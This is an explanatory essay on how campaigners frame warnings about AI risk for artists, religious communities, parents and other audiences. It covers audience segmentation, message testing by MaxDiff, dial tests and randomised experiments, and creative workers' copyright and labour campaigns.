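# How Warnings about AI Risk Are Framed for Different Audiences, Including Artists and Religious Communities

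## What does it mean to tailor a warning about AI to an audience?

Since 2023, a growing number of organisations have campaigned for limits on artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that it endangers people. Some of the dangers they describe are near harms, which people can already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, convincing fake images and chatbots that draw children into something like a friendship. Others fall under catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The catastrophic worry centres on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. Several leading AI companies intend to build it.

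The demands vary too. Campaigners have asked for labels on AI-generated content, criminal liability for executives whose products do serious harm, a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

An illustrator, a pastor and a parent could all sign a petition for such a ban, though probably for different reasons. A campaigner who wants all three signatures could send everyone the same letter, or could tailor the appeal by changing the frame, the examples or the speaker to suit each audience while asking for the same or a similar thing.

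### Frames, segments and messengers

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. For example, a leaflet about AI image generators could open with companies copying artists' work, which frames the issue as theft, or it could open with jobs or human dignity. The messenger is the person or organization that delivers the message. People could react quite differently to the same sentence depending on whether a Nobel laureate or a bereaved mother reads it out.

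A segment is a part of the public whose members share attitudes or circumstances, so that a campaigner can address them separately. The idea is well established in public health. *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment* describes segments based on demographic traits such as age, or on psychological ones such as values. Health researchers use "tailoring" more narrowly than AI campaigners need to. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* calls messages for a subgroup "targeted" and reserves "tailored" for messages adjusted to one person's own answers and needs. AI campaigners write mostly for groups, so most of their tailoring would count as targeting by that standard.

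### Framing and persuasion

Framing changes how much weight people give their existing beliefs when they form a judgement, whereas traditional persuasion changes the beliefs themselves, usually by giving people new facts. *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* (Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, 1997) draws this distinction for political communication and reports an experiment whose results supported it.

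Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose a person's attitude to a halt on superintelligence is a sum of considerations, each with a value *v* (how far it counts for or against the halt) and a weight *w* (how much it matters to the person at that moment):

attitude = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

An illustrator might think that a halt could delay medical cures (*v* = −2) but could also protect the illustrator's profession (*v* = +3). With a weight of 0.7 on cures and 0.3 on the profession, the illustrator's attitude is −1.4 + 0.9 = −0.5, which is mild opposition. A message about artists' livelihoods might reverse the two weights. The attitude would then be −0.6 + 2.1 = +1.5, and the illustrator would support the halt without having learned anything. Persuasion would change a value and keep the original weights. If the campaigner convinced the illustrator that specialised medical software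 could find the same cures without superintelligence, the −2 would become 0 and the attitude would become +0.9.

Real messages usually combine persuasion and framing, and campaigners disagree about which audience needs which. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay that circulated among AI safety advocates in early 2025, draws on an earlier paper about public opinion to argue that persuasion works badly on people who already know a subject well, while framing works better the more they know. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) By this reasoning, advocates had already convinced most of the machine-learning researchers, policymakers and internet enthusiasts they were going to convince. The general public was the better audience for facts, since many people did not know, for example, that engineers cannot fully explain how AI systems work. One reader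 replied that researchers revise their views on AI risk all the time. Another thought that an accusation of playing God would move ordinary people most, and a third suspected that advocates overrate that line because the people who like it are loud. These are all practitioners' opinions, and the essay acknowledges having no solid plan for reaching the public.

### One request, three audiences

The three short messages that follow are an illustration and do not come from any real campaign.

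An illustrator might warn another illustrator this way: "AI companies trained their image generators on our drawings without asking us. Now some of them are trying to build superintelligence, which would do nearly every kind of mental work better than people can, and they haven't asked us about that either. Please sign the petition to halt its development until the companies can show that it is safe."

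A minister might write to a fellow pastor, "From the golden calf onward, Scripture warns us against trusting in the work of our own hands. Superintelligence would be something we made and could not govern, set over people who bear God's image. Please sign the petition to halt superintelligence until its makers can show it is safe."

A mother might tell another parent, "One mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. The industry that put chatbots in front of our children now wants to build superintelligence, and nobody knows how to control it. Please sign the petition to halt superintelligence until its makers can show it is safe."

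| Audience | Frame | Example | Speaker | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | Consent and livelihood | Image generators trained on artists' work | Another illustrator | Halt superintelligence until its makers can show that it is safe |
| Pastor | Idolatry and human dignity | The golden calf | A fellow minister | The same |
| Parent | Protection of children | A teenager's suicide and a lawsuit | A mother | The same |

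The frame, example and speaker differ in each row, but the request is identical word for word. The illustrator and the parent first hear about an immediate harm. To get from there to the request, they have to accept that companies that behaved badly with a small product will behave badly with a far more powerful one. The pastor's message doesn't need this step, because the religious objection applies directly to superintelligence. None of the three messages mentions extinction, though it is the main reason many advocates want a halt.

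### From one message for everyone to many

The first prominent campaigns did not tailor their warnings to particular audiences. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. A single paragraph of the letter moves from propaganda to the loss of fulfilling jobs, then to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, then to loss of control over civilisation. Every reader got all of these frames, together with footnotes to academic papers. FLI's newsletter introduced the letter with the names of Yoshua Bengio, a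 leading AI scientist, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted, Silicon Valley did not heed it.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, reduced the message to one sentence, which said that lowering the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence made no specific demand, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as making such concerns easier to voice and showing how many experts shared them. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) accordingly presents the signers by their standing, listing three winners of the Turing Award (computing's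 highest honour), standard textbook authors, the two most-cited computer scientists and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Some advocates still consider expert authority the best approach. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about such risks, commented under *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* that in the group's own research, a leading AI professor speaking through a trusted news outlet seemed to work best. The founder also said that almost all media covered both 2023 statements.

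The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, took a middle approach, with one text but a much more varied set of signers. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Its preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of liberty and dignity to possible extinction.

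Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. So did the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The clergy included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the friar Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Among the entertainers were Stephen Fry, Kate Bush and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 sentence, called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* gives the early count, and by 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 signatures.

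The text was the same for everyone, so the framing came from the signers. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the launch press release (Hardin, 2026; web page now dated March 2026), includes their reasons. Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim objected to building them without "morally informed parameters". The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction, and described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Several signers also tried persuasion in the strict sense, arguing that narrower AI tools could cure diseases without superintelligence.

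Gordon-Levitt moved furthest from the scientists' case. In a video that TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* quotes, the actor accused the companies of wanting a product that will "seduce your kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies" for profit, and said this was what they meant by superintelligence. The video ends with the petition's two conditions, proof of safety and public consent. But the press release defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is very different from a product that imitates a friend and sells advertising. His framing therefore also changed what "superintelligence" appeared to mean in the request.

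Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, noted that even the broader list of signers lacked Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both of whom had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. One plausible reason is that the earlier sentence required nothing of their companies. Dupré also objected that the new statement left out harm that existing AI was already causing, such as nonconsensual pornography and mental health crises among chatbot users.

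In 2026 campaigners began to change the wording of the warnings themselves. FLI's Protect What's Human campaign, with a budget of up to $8 million, started in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) quotes advertisements that praise the "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and say a machine cannot "teach a son right from wrong". One of the campaign's messengers is Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The quoted text mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. The demand has also changed, from a prohibition to "common-sense safety standards".

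The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed a month later. Its 33 principles include mandatory labels for bots and no legal personhood for AI. Its backers have described it in very different terms. In *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies recommends the principles as a defence of the family against a "transhumanist project". The online campaign group Ekō opens its appeal for signatures, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom it describes as billionaires who treat the world as a laboratory and the rest of humanity as "test subjects".

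Other messages have narrower audiences. The Creators Coalition on AI speaks to people in creative work, and FLI has made grants for work with religious communities. In October 2026, a group named Guardrails Action sent a letter to political candidates. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that the group warned them of "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety regulation. This warning appeals to candidates' interest in winning.

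### Who does this work

Campaign groups such as FLI, ControlAI and Pause AI do much of the tailoring. All three are among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the Congress of Christian Leaders. These partners bring members who already trust them, and they have their own aims, such as protecting their members' jobs. Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, also personally endorsed the declaration.

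Groups that warn about AI are unequally funded. FLI can pay for advertising in five states, while *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes the smaller volunteer groups as badly underfunded. Gates founded one of those groups, and most of the organisations in the survey wrote their own entries, which nobody checked independently. The AI industry also pays for messages. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), Build American AI, an offshoot of a pro-AI political fund, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation.

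Research institutes and pollsters supply the evidence about what people think, often for organisations that want a particular answer. FLI released its own poll with the October 2025 statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of the American adults polled thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and that another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. (Transformer disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.) Only 5% favoured unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from these results that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure appears to count everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, but only 64% chose a ban or a delay.

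## How do campaigners choose their audiences, write for them and test the result?

To tailor a warning, a campaigner has to choose whom to reach, learn what those people already care about, write the message, find someone to deliver it, and then test and revise it. A volunteer group might do all of this over a weekend, relying on its own judgement. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to treat AI as a priority, surveyed about 10,000 people before it chose an audience.

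### Choosing whom to reach

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) to find groups that were worried about AI and likely to act on that worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) describes the method. Respondents saw fifteen pairs of opposed statements and marked their position between each pair on a slider. Seismic wrote the pairs to divide people, because statements that nearly everyone accepts would not distinguish one group from another.

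The analysts first put the fifteen answers on a common scale. From each answer they subtracted the average for that question, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread:

*z* = (answer − average) / standard deviation

Without this step, the questions with the most varied answers would have dominated the result. The analysts also weighted respondents so that each national sample matched its population and each country counted equally. Poland therefore shaped the segments as much as the United States did, which the paper lists among its limitations.

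The next calculation, principal component analysis, combines questions whose answers move together. If people who expect AI to destroy jobs also tend to distrust AI companies and to think the rich will take the gains, one score could stand in for all three answers. The first score is the weighted sum of the fifteen answers that varies most from person to person. Each later score is the weighted sum that varies most while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. This keeps a topic from dominating the result just because the questionnaire asked more about it. If Seismic had asked five times as many questions about civic life as about the economy, the raw answers would have sorted people mainly by civic life. The first three scores accounted for 49% of the variation, so the public did not simply line up from pro-AI to anti-AI.

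A Gaussian mixture model then sorted people into segments. It treats each respondent as a point, with one axis for each combined score, and assumes that the points form overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The computer starts with a guess at where the clusters lie. It calculates the probability that each person belongs to each cluster, moves and reshapes the clusters to fit their likely members better, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Clusters can differ in size and shape, so a small, tight group can remain separate from a large, loose one nearby.

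Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit, so the analysts needed a reason to stop. They used the Bayesian Information Criterion, which charges a price for complexity:

BIC = −2 log *L* + *k* log *n*

Here *L* is the likelihood of the survey answers under the model, *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower value is better, and the analysts used this criterion to choose twenty segments. They then assigned each respondent to the most probable segment, so someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one segment and a 35% chance of belonging to another counts wholly as a member of the first.

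I would not read the result as a discovery of twenty kinds of people.

A mixture model readily fits several bell curves to a single skewed population, which can split one audience into several segments. The segments are also small, averaging only about 500 respondents, or 100 per country, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

Seismic singled out five of the twenty groups because their members worried about AI, or thought their jobs were exposed to it, and also took civic action more often than most people. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) names them as Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. The later paper focuses on the Urbanites and the Guardians, and calls the latter World Guardians.

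Seismic extrapolates that there are about 20.2 million Tech-Positive Urbanites across the five countries. They are well educated, follow the news closely and join protests far more often than other people in their countries. They use AI eagerly and are more willing than average to let it manage their money or mentor their children. Most have mid-level white-collar jobs, often technical ones, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. Mocking chatbots in a leaflet would probably alienate them, but writing about their careers might not.

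World Guardians, about 31.2 million people, tend to be richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They get their news from television, vote reliably and sign petitions. They feel fairly secure in their jobs and worry more about the wider world, with 57% concerned about AI decisions in warfare and 54% about AI in politics. Six in ten think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any segment.

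The survey shows that people in these segments are worried and report a lot of civic activity, which is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that they are the easiest people to mobilise. Seismic later tested messages but reported the results by age, sex, parenthood and vote, not by segment, so it did not check whether either group responds to the messages the paper recommends for it.

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a report for the research group Diffusion, instead sorts British adults into six "mindsets" by their views of AI itself, including how worried or excited they are and who they think will gain from it. Diffusion's *California AI Compass* had applied similar statistical methods to 1,400 Californians. The largest British bloc in favour of regulation, the Alarmed Populists, makes up about a fifth of the public. The report's online edition, *UK Compass*, urges funders to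 reach them through local media, television and Facebook, because most AI campaigning happens online and in London. Seismic's two favoured segments are easier for existing campaigns to find, but a movement built on them could miss many of the people who feel most strongly.

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, chooses its audiences without using statistics. Its *Communication Strategy* lists "normal people", existing followers, students, journalists, politicians and unions. It also lists people PauseAI considers not worth the time, including AI enthusiasts who already know the arguments and committed opponents such as the "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to speed up.

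The case for approaching unions is that they are well organised and their members' jobs are at risk. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) describes a gathering in April at which the heads of many of the largest American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders in denouncing "AI oligarchs", but they called for an equitable rollout with workers in charge. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* quotes the Communications Workers of America as aiming "not to stop new technologies" but to share their benefits. A speech about jobs may get PauseAI a hearing from unions, but it will still be hard to persuade them to support the moratorium.

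### Learning what they already care about

Few people name AI when a pollster asks about the country's biggest problems. Seismic therefore asks people which problems worry them and whether AI will make those problems better or worse. The think tank Futurion (2026) worked with Seismic on a similar survey in Sweden. Swedes ranked war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as their top concerns and expected AI to make both worse. They were most pessimistic about its effect on disinformation and unemployment, and they worried more about unemployment than did people in the five countries Seismic had surveyed the year before. Health care was one of the few areas where they expected AI to help. A Swedish campaigner could reasonably open with jobs but would be unwise to open by attacking medical AI.

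Focus groups can show the concerns behind such answers. In Seismic's groups, held when American unemployment was only 4.2%, people who talked about jobs often moved on to respect and feeling replaceable. A message only about lost wages might miss much of what bothers them.

The FrameWorks Institute, a think tank that studies how to talk about social problems, looks for the habits of thought that underlie opinions. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes several that hinder campaigners. Many people assume that technology is basically good and that AI is objective. When AI does harm, they blame a "bad actor" who misused it, and so see little reason to regulate the companies. Others picture AI and humanity as opponents, which makes it hard to notice the people who design the systems and decide where to use them.

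A volunteer with no research budget can write a persona, a portrait of one imaginary member of the audience. *Example Audience Persona for Pause AI Brochure* describes Kim, a 38-year-old who coaches youth soccer and works part-time as a barista. Kim is politically moderate, short of time and mildly suspicious of big technology companies. She thinks of AI as something from the future, like robots in films. She worries about automation but has not connected it with her own work, and she wants children to have good opportunities. The template advises writers to base personas on interviews and real people. Without that research, writers tend to give a persona their own concerns.

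### Writing the message

PauseAI gives its speakers a fixed core message and lets them adapt the rest. In one playbook, it says every spokesperson should at least be able to explain to anyone, from a journalist to a neighbour, that AI is already powerful, that it is improving fast, that there may be less than a decade to act, and that nobody knows how to make it safe. It warns speakers against starting with science fiction. It advises them to begin with things people have seen, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer-service workers, and then say that far more powerful systems are on the way, citing the AI companies' own predictions.

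Campaigners mostly tailor the part of a speech that explains the problem. PauseAI's guide for local organisers suggests spending more time on automation with a labour group. Its sample letter to a climate group compares AI companies with fossil-fuel companies and mentions how much energy it takes to train AI, which gives readers a reason to keep reading. But the letter opens with the proposed moratorium and says that experts admit the technology could threaten civilisation. Including that warning fits PauseAI's rule against "tactical self-censorship", its term for hiding how worried one is in order to look credible. PauseAI's plans also name artists and concerned parents as possible allies, and the rule would apply to messages for them too.

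FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for advocates, recommends almost the opposite approach, in which a whole coalition shares one explanation and varies the examples. It advises writers to first define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and to add that it lacks human awareness. They should then point out the people who choose the data, build the system and act on its results. It suggests two metaphors to explain bias: AI "echoes" the inequality in its data and then "amplifies" it. The message should present AI as a question of who holds power, appeal to justice and end by proposing public rules.

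An education group and a housing group could both use this script. Following the toolkit, they would explain for each example what decision is at stake, which data the system uses, how existing inequality shaped the data and who gets hurt. In policing, for instance, software trained on arrest records may send more officers to neighbourhoods that police already patrol too heavily, which leads to more arrests there.

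FrameWorks and PauseAI give conflicting advice on substance as well as style. FrameWorks wants its definition of AI to push existential fears into the background, and reports that some interviewees who had expected AI to take over seemed reassured on learning that it has no consciousness. PauseAI tells its members to describe AI models as "digital brains" that nobody fully understands, and to explain that a system need not be sentient to be dangerous. PauseAI's reasoning is better on this point, because a system could pursue a harmful course, and be hard to stop, without being aware of anything. The reassured interviewees therefore drew a conclusion that the definition doesn't support. The definition may work well for starting a conversation about bias and regulation, which was FrameWorks's aim, but it would be awkward for a coalition that also wants to warn about superintelligence.

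The toolkit is written for "progressive movements", and several sample messages in the FrameWorks Institute's earlier report mention harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities. Conservative and religious partners might want different wording, even when they agree about the rules.

### Picking a messenger

Kim, the imaginary soccer coach in the template for PauseAI's brochure, would sooner believe a teacher, a news anchor or a respected local figure than an activist group. Since PauseAI is itself an activist group, this suggests that it should ask a teacher to hand the brochure out. PauseAI generally advises deferring to experts, because a warning about extinction sounds less crazy when it comes from the most-cited scientists in the field.

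Experts only help if the audience has heard of them. In five focus groups that Diffusion held in Britain, no participant could name a credible British voice on AI. Diffusion recommends that funders support popular figures who come from the communities that campaigns need to persuade and have the kind of reach that the naturalist David Attenborough has. This is a sensible guess, but Seismic, FrameWorks and Diffusion all tested wording without varying the speaker, so their results are of little help in choosing a speaker.

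### Testing with MaxDiff

When pollsters ask people to rate messages one at a time, people often give high marks to nearly all of them. MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, makes respondents choose the most and least compelling of a few messages, then do the same with another set.

Seismic used this method on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. It wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes, and kept them similar in length. Each person answered fifteen questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random. The number of times an average message appeared is therefore:

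1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543

A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked best − times picked worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1, if everyone who sees the message picks it as worst, to +1, if everyone picks it as best. Trippenbach and colleagues do not print a formula, but they say a score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst about equally often, which fits the formula used here. The counts below are invented.

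| Invented message | Picked best | Picked worst | Picked neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,240 | 531 | 1,772 | +0.20 |
| B | 531 | 1,240 | 1,772 | −0.20 |
| C | 1,400 | 1,400 | 743 | 0 |
| D | 300 | 300 | 2,943 | 0 |

Message A clearly beats message B. Messages C and D have the same score, but C divides people sharply and hardly anyone has a view about D. A campaigner writing to one segment might do very well with C, so it helps to look at the counts behind a score.

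Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the messages' scores must average about zero. The scores could look the same whether all eighteen messages were compelling or all were dull. MaxDiff can therefore rank messages but cannot show that any of them changes a mind. In Seismic's test, messages about jobs and children scored highest and those about existential risk scored lowest, but the existential risk messages could still have helped, had no effect or done harm. The question asked what would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition, but people are not very good at predicting their own actions.

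### Dial tests

In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. Campaigners can use the results to find the sentence where listeners start to like or dislike a speech.

Diffusion tested five recorded messages in its December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults. The messages argued for an independent regulator, payment for creators, a say for workers, safeguards against runaway AI, and innovation under clear rules. Listeners rated persuasiveness from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and gave a separate rating after they had time to think. During the message about creators' copyright, the average rating rose 11.6 points in eight seconds as the speaker reached the line "that's not progress; it's robbery".

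The workers' message and the innovation message scored almost the same on the dial, at 68.8 and 68.7. In the later rating, after listeners had reflected, the workers' message scored 72.2 and the innovation message 67.1. A campaign that relied on the dial alone would have treated them as equally good.

A falling dial is also hard to interpret, because listeners may dislike the people a message criticises or disagree with the message itself. Diffusion interpreted two falls differently, and may have been right both times. When the workers' message accused global corporations of planning to replace British staff, one mindset's average fell to 47.5, and Diffusion concluded that listeners disliked the corporations and that the passage was working as intended. When the average for the runaway-AI message fell to 49.7, Diffusion concluded that listeners were drifting towards disagreement with the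 message.

Diffusion also says that the best predictor of success was whether a message named specific actors, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. This is plausible advice, but it rests on five messages that also differed in subject and tone. Testing it would require two versions of the same message, one that names the company and one that doesn't, each played to a different random group.

### Randomised experiments

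Such a comparison is a randomised experiment. Researchers assign people by chance to read one message, another message or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in the answers larger than luck would produce must come from the message:

effect = average answer with the message − average answer without it

Asking people the same questions before and after they read a message is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. In a pilot, FrameWorks asked 250 people nine questions about AI, showed each of them one of five definitions and repeated the questions. Understanding improved, and FrameWorks credited the definitions. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice.

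The main FrameWorks experiments compared people who each read one short message with a control group who read nothing. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, 7,867 American adults took part in three surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. Each message stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then answered questions, and the researchers combined the answers into scores out of 100. They also ran 100 short interviews and six group discussions, which showed how people used the frames in conversation.

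The effects were modest. A message that tied the echo metaphor to social power raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5% compared with the control group, while the metaphor alone raised it by 1.75%. Explaining the human role in AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by roughly 4 to 6%.

The researchers compared people who read each message with people who read none, not with people who read the other messages, so part of any effect may come from reading anything about biased AI. They tested 32 messages on at least five groups of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. At their significance threshold, about eight would appear significant by chance even if no message had any effect, and the supplement doesn't mention correcting for this. The surveys also ended four months after ChatGPT's release, three years before FrameWorks published its advice. People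 who have since used chatbots every day might respond differently.

The larger gap is in the evidence on policy. According to the toolkit, talking about power increases support for regulation. FrameWorks asked about support for specific policies, but the charts it published to back its recommendations show only changes in understanding. All the messages were about bias, so the results don't show how frames about jobs, children or extinction would have done.

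Diffusion also included an experiment on whether to present AI regulation as a matter of dependence on the United States or competition with China. The message about the United States produced a lift of 10 percentage points, and the one about China produced a lift of 2. Because the experiment used random assignment, it is firmer evidence than the report's conclusions about its five recordings.

Experiments that test messages need a lot of people. If half of the public supports a ban and a campaigner puts 500 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 6 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes more than 2,100 people per group. Testing whether a message works better on one of two equally sized audiences takes about four times as many people as measuring its overall effect with the same precision. This is one reason campaigners often have good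 evidence that a message works but very little evidence that tailoring it helps.

None of these studies measured what people did afterwards. A group with a large mailing list could do so at little cost by sending two versions of an email to random halves of the list and counting the signatures or calls to representatives that each version produced. The result would apply to people already on the list, who may be quite unlike Kim.

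### Revising

Test results often suggest ways to revise a message. FrameWorks tried seven metaphors in its first interviews, including steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. It also tried a paper-shredding metaphor in a survey. Its current advice keeps the amplifier metaphor and adds an echo metaphor.

Participants in Diffusion's focus groups rewrote a message themselves. Most agreed that workers needed protection, but several disliked the patriotic opening of the workers' message, and one political historian said that the right-wing party Reform UK would use the same framing better. Flora, an employment lawyer, said, "Keep the substance. Lose the flag," and proposed opening instead with workers in call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

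Her version sounds better, but it would still need its own test. The original scored 79.4 among Alarmed Populists and 69.6 among Hopeful Regulators, who want AI's benefits along with rules. The flag may have been part of its appeal to the Populists.

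## How is AI risk put to artists and other creative workers?

Actors' and writers' unions, authors' societies and music organisations were already warning their members about AI when safety campaigners sought artists' support. These groups had lawyers, picket lines and famous supporters behind them, and they mostly wanted their members to have payment, credit and control over their own work. Campaigners who want illustrators to sign a petition against superintelligence have to start from those demands.

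Existing campaigns use four frames: companies use people's work without permission, jobs disappear, software copies faces and voices, and machine output devalues human creativity. A single text often contains two or three.

### Work used without permission

In October 2024, thousands of writers, musicians and actors signed a one-sentence statement calling the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". The signers included Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Thom Yorke of Radiohead and the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro (Associated Press in Fortune, 2024). The statement combines a complaint about permission with one about income, so a wealthy songwriter could sign it as readily as a struggling one.

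In January 2026, a letter from the Human Artistry Campaign, an alliance of creative-industry groups, called the use of creators' work "theft - plain and simple", as quoted in Complex's *Common, Scarlett Johansson, and More Back Anti-AI ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*. *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future* (Sato, 2026) reports that about 800 people signed, including the novelist George Saunders, the actor Cate Blanchett and the band R.E.M.

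The letter is angry in tone but supports AI development. It praises companies that have signed licensing deals and says "we can have advanced, rapidly developing AI" while respecting creators' rights. That position is hard to reconcile with a halt on superintelligence, because people who want a halt oppose rapid development. An artist could sign both the letter and a call for a halt, but only if they believed AI should develop quickly up to some point and then stop.

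The description "theft" is also legally disputed. American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, under a doctrine called fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its library of pirated copies was not. A few months later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit. The word therefore fits the pirated copies better than the training itself.

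Other courts have yet to settle the question. On 29 October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, announced a brief in the litigation against OpenAI under a headline about AI's "stealing of creative works". Five days later Fischer (2026), in *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft*, reported that the film industry had sided with the New York Times in a case that had become a proxy fight over the wider creative economy.

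A more modest proposal in Congress, the CLEAR Act, would require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced it in February 2026. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published endorsements from the recording industry and from unions that want to know whose work the companies use so that they can seek consent and payment for their members.

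In February 2025 more than a thousand British musicians, including Kate Bush, released *Is This What We Want?*, a silent album recorded in empty studios, to protest a government proposal to let companies train AI on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. In order, the track titles read "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies." Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led several attempts to add a transparency duty to a data bill, but the bill became law that June without it. Kidron has since co-led a project on voluntary good practice, which the University of Oxford's *Manifesto for transparency* describes as protecting creators' rights "while enabling AI to develop".

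### Losing the work altogether

The livelihood frame was most prominent in 2023, when Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike. The Writers Guild of America, whose strike lasted 148 days, asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts and not to train AI on its members' scripts. Reynolds (2023), in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, wrote that the unions recognised AI as "a potentially existential threat", meaning a threat to their members' professions. Safety campaigners use "existential" to mean the end of humanity, so they and the unions could easily agree that AI is an existential threat without noticing that they mean different things.

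The writers won substantial protections in their 2023 contract. Studios cannot treat AI output as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, and they must tell a writer when material they provide was generated by AI. The contract did not settle whether writers' work can be used to train AI.

All three main Hollywood guilds bargained again in 2026, and people disagree about how well they did. Lindsay (2026), in *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections*, reports that Nolan, who leads the Directors Guild, praised its "excellent language and guardrails" on AI and said the rest was up to the studios. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), a partisan attack from the left, called the writers' and actors' contracts a "coordinated betrayal" by union officials. By then, according to Snow (2026) in *Hollywood's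 AI war cools off*, studios and creative workers were moving from resistance to cautious adoption.

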